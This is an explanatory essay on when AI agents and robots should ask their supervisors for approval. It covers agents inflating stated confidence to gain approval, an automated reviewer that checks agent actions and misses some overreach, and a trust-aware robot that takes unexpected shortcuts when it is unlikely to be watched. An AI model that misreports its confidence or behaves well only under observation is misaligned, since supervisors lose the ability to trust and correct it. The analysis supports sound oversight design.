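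The agent's reasons for stopping suggest that many of its questions don't come from doubt about its own ability. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), to get missing passwords or access (12%), and to get approval before acting (11%). An agent that asks which approach the user prefers may be quite sure it could carry out either, but the question is still useful because only the user can settle it.

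They may matter most where people are otherwise least involved. On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on tasks of minimal complexity, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, since the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### When confidence buys autonomy

The system's confidence becomes less trustworthy if the system gains something by acting alone. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that knows the true chance *p* that its action will succeed, while its supervisor does not. The agent states a confidence *s*, and the supervisor has committed in advance to a rule that decides approval from *s*. With a simple threshold *t*, the agent's reward is

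reward = *g* (if approved) − *k* × (*s* − *p*)²

where *g* is what the agent gains from approval and *k* is how heavily its training penalises inaccurate confidence. If *p* is below the threshold, an honest agent gets no approval. By stating exactly *t*, it gains *g* and loses *k* × (*t* − *p*)², so exaggerating pays whenever

*g* > *k* × (*t* − *p*)²

Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and *g* is one-hundredth of *k*. The agent then does better by exaggerating for any plan with a true chance of success above 0.85. For example, the supervisor would see 0.95 on a plan whose true chance is 0.86.

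The supervisor can respond by raising the threshold. If *g* is 0.0016 times *k*, exaggerating a plan's chance is worthwhile only up to 0.04, so a threshold of 0.99 lets through exactly the plans with a true chance of 0.95 or more. The supervisor then approves the right plans, even though many of the stated confidences are false. This fails when *g* is more than 1/400 of *k*, because the required threshold would exceed 1. It also depends on the supervisor knowing *g* and *k*, and on the gain being the same for every plan.

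The trilemma concerns three properties. A *helpful* agent always chooses the most valuable action, a *calibrated* one always states its true chance of success, and a fully *autonomous* one always gets approval. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can have all three if the most valuable action sometimes has a true chance of success below the approval threshold. On such a task, stating that chance honestly leads to refusal, so the agent must exaggerate, accept the refusal or choose a safer but less valuable action. This result is less troubling than the incentive to exaggerate, since a threshold exists to stop some plans.

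"Calibrated" here means that the stated confidence is right for each individual plan. An agent that states its average success rate for every plan is calibrated in the usual, weaker sense, and it escapes the trilemma if that average meets the threshold. But the supervisor learns nothing from that figure about the particular plan under review. A company would miss this problem if it checked only whether 95% of the plans marked "95%" succeed.

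Lovén and colleagues also report that experiments with language models confirmed five hypotheses drawn from the theory, with a replication on two other model families. They caution that the largest effects came from a method that inflates their size. How far the theory applies to a product depends on whether its training rewards approval. Developers would create such a reward if they treated approvals as a sign of success, as Mitchell and colleagues fear they may.

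Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions. In one, the agent hands every task below the threshold to a competent person or system, and a mechanism enforces honest reporting. In the other, a separate critic estimates the confidence, and its trainers reward it only for accuracy. The critic has no incentive to exaggerate, but it needs as much information about the plan as the agent has. If its estimates are noisy, some plans just below the threshold will get through.

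### A second automated reviewer

Claude Code's automated review separates the roles in a similar way, although its reviewer judges whether the user authorised an action, not how likely the action is to succeed. Fixed rules first let through edits inside the project and actions that change nothing, such as reading files. A language model then reviews most other actions before they take effect. It starts with a quick yes-or-no check that is biased toward blocking, and reasons at length only about actions that fail this check.

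The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In its tests, including explanations and the results of earlier actions made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went too far. Without them, though, the reviewer sometimes lacks context. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

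When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. The agent can therefore usually respond to a mistaken block by making another attempt without interrupting the user.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to the agent overwriting the project's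 history.

These rates also mean that most of the actions the reviewer blocks may be harmless. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions contain ten dangerous ones, and the reviewer stops about eight of them along with about 40 harmless ones. Sending all 48 to a supervisor would recreate the original problem on a smaller scale, because the supervisor would refuse only about one request in six.

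Anthropic began making automated review the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced the same for most Claude apps in October. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual and automated approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded them from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 was roughly equivalent to deleting rows from a live database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones.

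Users or their employers chose which kind of approval a session used. Because the choice was not random, their reasons for it could affect the result. Anthropic had advised against replacing careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, so people who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each method handled 10,000 sessions, and ten under each ended in severe harm. If the safety systems flagged those ten and 149 others under manual approval, the harmful share would be 10/159, or 6.3%. If they flagged the ten and 407 others under automated review, it would be 10/417, or 2.4%. The two methods would be equally safe, and the percentages would differ only because the systems flagged different numbers of harmless sessions.

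The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because automated review lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more chances to do harm in each session. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap could be due to chance. The test with planted commands is better evidence because the reviewer and the human testers faced the same commands. To settle the question in real use, Anthropic would have to assign willing users to one method at random and count the harm in all their sessions.

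### Asking according to the supervisor's trust

A system can also take account of how its supervisor is likely to react. Mangalindan and Srivastava used their model of the students' trust to design a shelf robot that decides when to ask for help. When the robot asked, the student took over and steered the arm with a joystick, and the team earned 1 point for the request. As in the earlier experiment, the team gained 3 points for an uninterrupted success, lost 4 for an uninterrupted failure and got nothing for an interruption.

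On a hard task, where the robot succeeds 75% of the time, an uninterrupted attempt is worth

0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points

If *c* is the chance that the student lets the robot continue, trying is worth 1.25*c* and asking is worth 1, so the robot should try when *c* is above 0.8. On an easy task, an uninterrupted attempt is worth 2.72 points and students almost never interrupt, so the robot should never ask.

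The students' behaviour on hard tasks gave this estimate of *c*:

*c* = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.2 × trust + 0.4 × engagement − 2.7))

Engagement measures, from 0 to 10, how well the student is doing at the ball-tracking game. At a typical engagement of 8.5, *c* falls below 0.8 when trust is below about 3.4. At an engagement of 7, the trust threshold rises to about 6.4. At 5, *c* is below 0.8 at every level of trust on the scale, so the robot should always ask.

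This simple calculation leaves out the points from the tracking game and the effect of each choice on later trials. Mangalindan and Srivastava's method includes both and looks five trials ahead, but leads to a similar policy. The robot never asks on easy tasks. On hard tasks, it always asks when engagement is below 5. When engagement is 5 or higher, it asks only if trust is below a threshold, which falls as engagement rises.

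The policy is awkward as a safety measure because the robot asks when the student is likely to interrupt, not when the attempt is likelier to fail. Its chance of success on a hard task is the same whoever is watching, yet it consults suspicious students who are watching closely and goes ahead with trusting students who are busy. This works at a 75% success rate, since an uninterrupted attempt is then worth more than asking. But if the true rate were below 5/7, or about 71%, the robot should always ask. If it still assumed 75%, it would go ahead exactly when the student was unlikely to stop it.

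Five people tested the policy. Each did 30 trials with a robot that used it and 30 with one that never asked. The software estimated their trust from their interruptions and tracking scores, without asking them to rate their trust. The median score was 65.75 with the new policy and 57 without it, and people interrupted the robot 16 times in total, compared with 23. Some of that reduction is automatic, because a robot that asks more makes fewer attempts that anyone can interrupt. The test shows that the method can work without trust ratings, but five people are too few to show how much it helps.

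### The expected route and the cheaper one

A robot can also use its supervisor's level of trust to decide what kind of plan to carry out. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) consider a supervisor who can either watch the robot, and possibly stop it, or do something else. The robot can identify both the plan the supervisor expects and a more efficient one that looks wrong to the supervisor because their maps of the site differ.

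Suppose the inspection robot's expected route takes 30 minutes and an odd-looking shortcut takes 20. If the supervisor sees the shortcut and stops the robot, the wasted trip and the missed inspection cost the equivalent of 50 minutes. With *m* as the chance that the supervisor is watching, the shortcut's average cost is

20(1 − *m*) + 50*m* = 20 + 30*m*

The shortcut is the better choice on average when *m* is below one-third. In the experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, people watched in about 72% of rounds at the lowest of four trust levels, then 64%, 52% and 23% as trust rose. At those rates, the shortcut would be worthwhile only with a supervisor at the highest trust level.

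The full model also includes the effect on future trust. An expected plan raises trust by one level. An unexpected plan that succeeds unseen does the same, but if the supervisor sees it, trust stays the same or falls. The robot chooses the plans that minimise total cost over time, with later costs counting for less. Under most of the settings Zahedi and colleagues tried, the robot followed the expected plan at the two lower levels of trust and the lower-cost plan at the two higher levels.

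Seventy-nine people, nearly all students, were recruited to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images, at the risk of losing points if the robot failed. The robot followed the trust-aware policy, always took the expected route, always took the more efficient route, or chose between the two routes at random.

Trust in the last round averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the lower-cost route. The growth in trust did not differ significantly between the trust-aware robot and the one that always took the expected route. The average total cost, including the time people spent watching, was 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the one that always took the expected route.

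That large saving comes mostly from one task. On three of the four tasks, the expected route's cost was only 2 to 9 higher than that of the lower-cost route. On the fourth, which participants got whenever their trust was at the highest level, the expected route's cost was 500, compared with 19. The reported test statistic for the saving, 9.63, also does not fit the published averages and standard deviations, which give about 3 at most.

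The trust results have a different weakness, which is that they probably exclude some of the most trusting participants. Zahedi and colleagues left out anyone who had watched three or fewer rounds, because they had seen too little of the robot, but people who trusted the robot were the least likely to watch. The published statistics imply that only 28 of the 42 people in the trust-aware and always-expected groups remained in the comparison between them.

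### Managing trust instead of earning it

A system that models its supervisor's trust could use the model to raise trust without improving its plans, and both of these models allow this. In the shelf experiment, the fitted equation implies that when trust is at 4, a request for help on a hard task raises it to 4.2. During data collection for this equation, the robot asked for help at random on 30% of hard tasks, so its requests didn't indicate whether it would have failed. A request might deserve some credit if it showed that the robot could recognize tasks it was likely to fail.

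The planning model raises a more serious concern, because the robot behaves as expected while the supervisor is likely to watch, then switches to shortcuts once the supervisor mostly looks away. The supervisor's trust is based on the expected routes but gets applied to the shortcuts. Suppose 99% of the expected routes are sound but only 90% of the shortcuts. A supervisor who has watched a hundred expected routes has good reason to trust the robot, and no way of knowing that the next plan is a shortcut and falls short of the 0.95 needed for approval.

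Zahedi and colleagues defend their approach on the grounds that their robot's map is correct. If the shortcuts work, the supervisor is wrong to be suspicious, and getting around that suspicion saves time at no risk. They acknowledge that real robots can be wrong, and suggest adding a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the robot does not build up trust it doesn't deserve. However, the robot weights that penalty by its own estimate of how often it will fail, so the penalty gives the least protection when the robot is overconfident.

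The robot could gain acceptance for the shortcut more honestly by telling the supervisor that the passage is open. In the model, this explanation can make the shortcut the expected plan, so the supervisor's trust would apply to the route the robot is about to take. The experiment did not test explanations, so it doesn't show whether they would take more resources than they save.

Designers can also limit what a trust estimate may decide. The estimate could determine when the supervisor receives a question or how much detail it includes, while a fixed rule requires approval of plans for any deck where people are working, however much the supervisor trusts the robot. The control room could also review a random selection of the remaining plans, without revealing the selection to the robot in advance. The robot could not then produce worse plans only when they would go unreviewed, and the reviewed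 plans would be a fair sample of the rest, though a small sample can easily miss rare failures.
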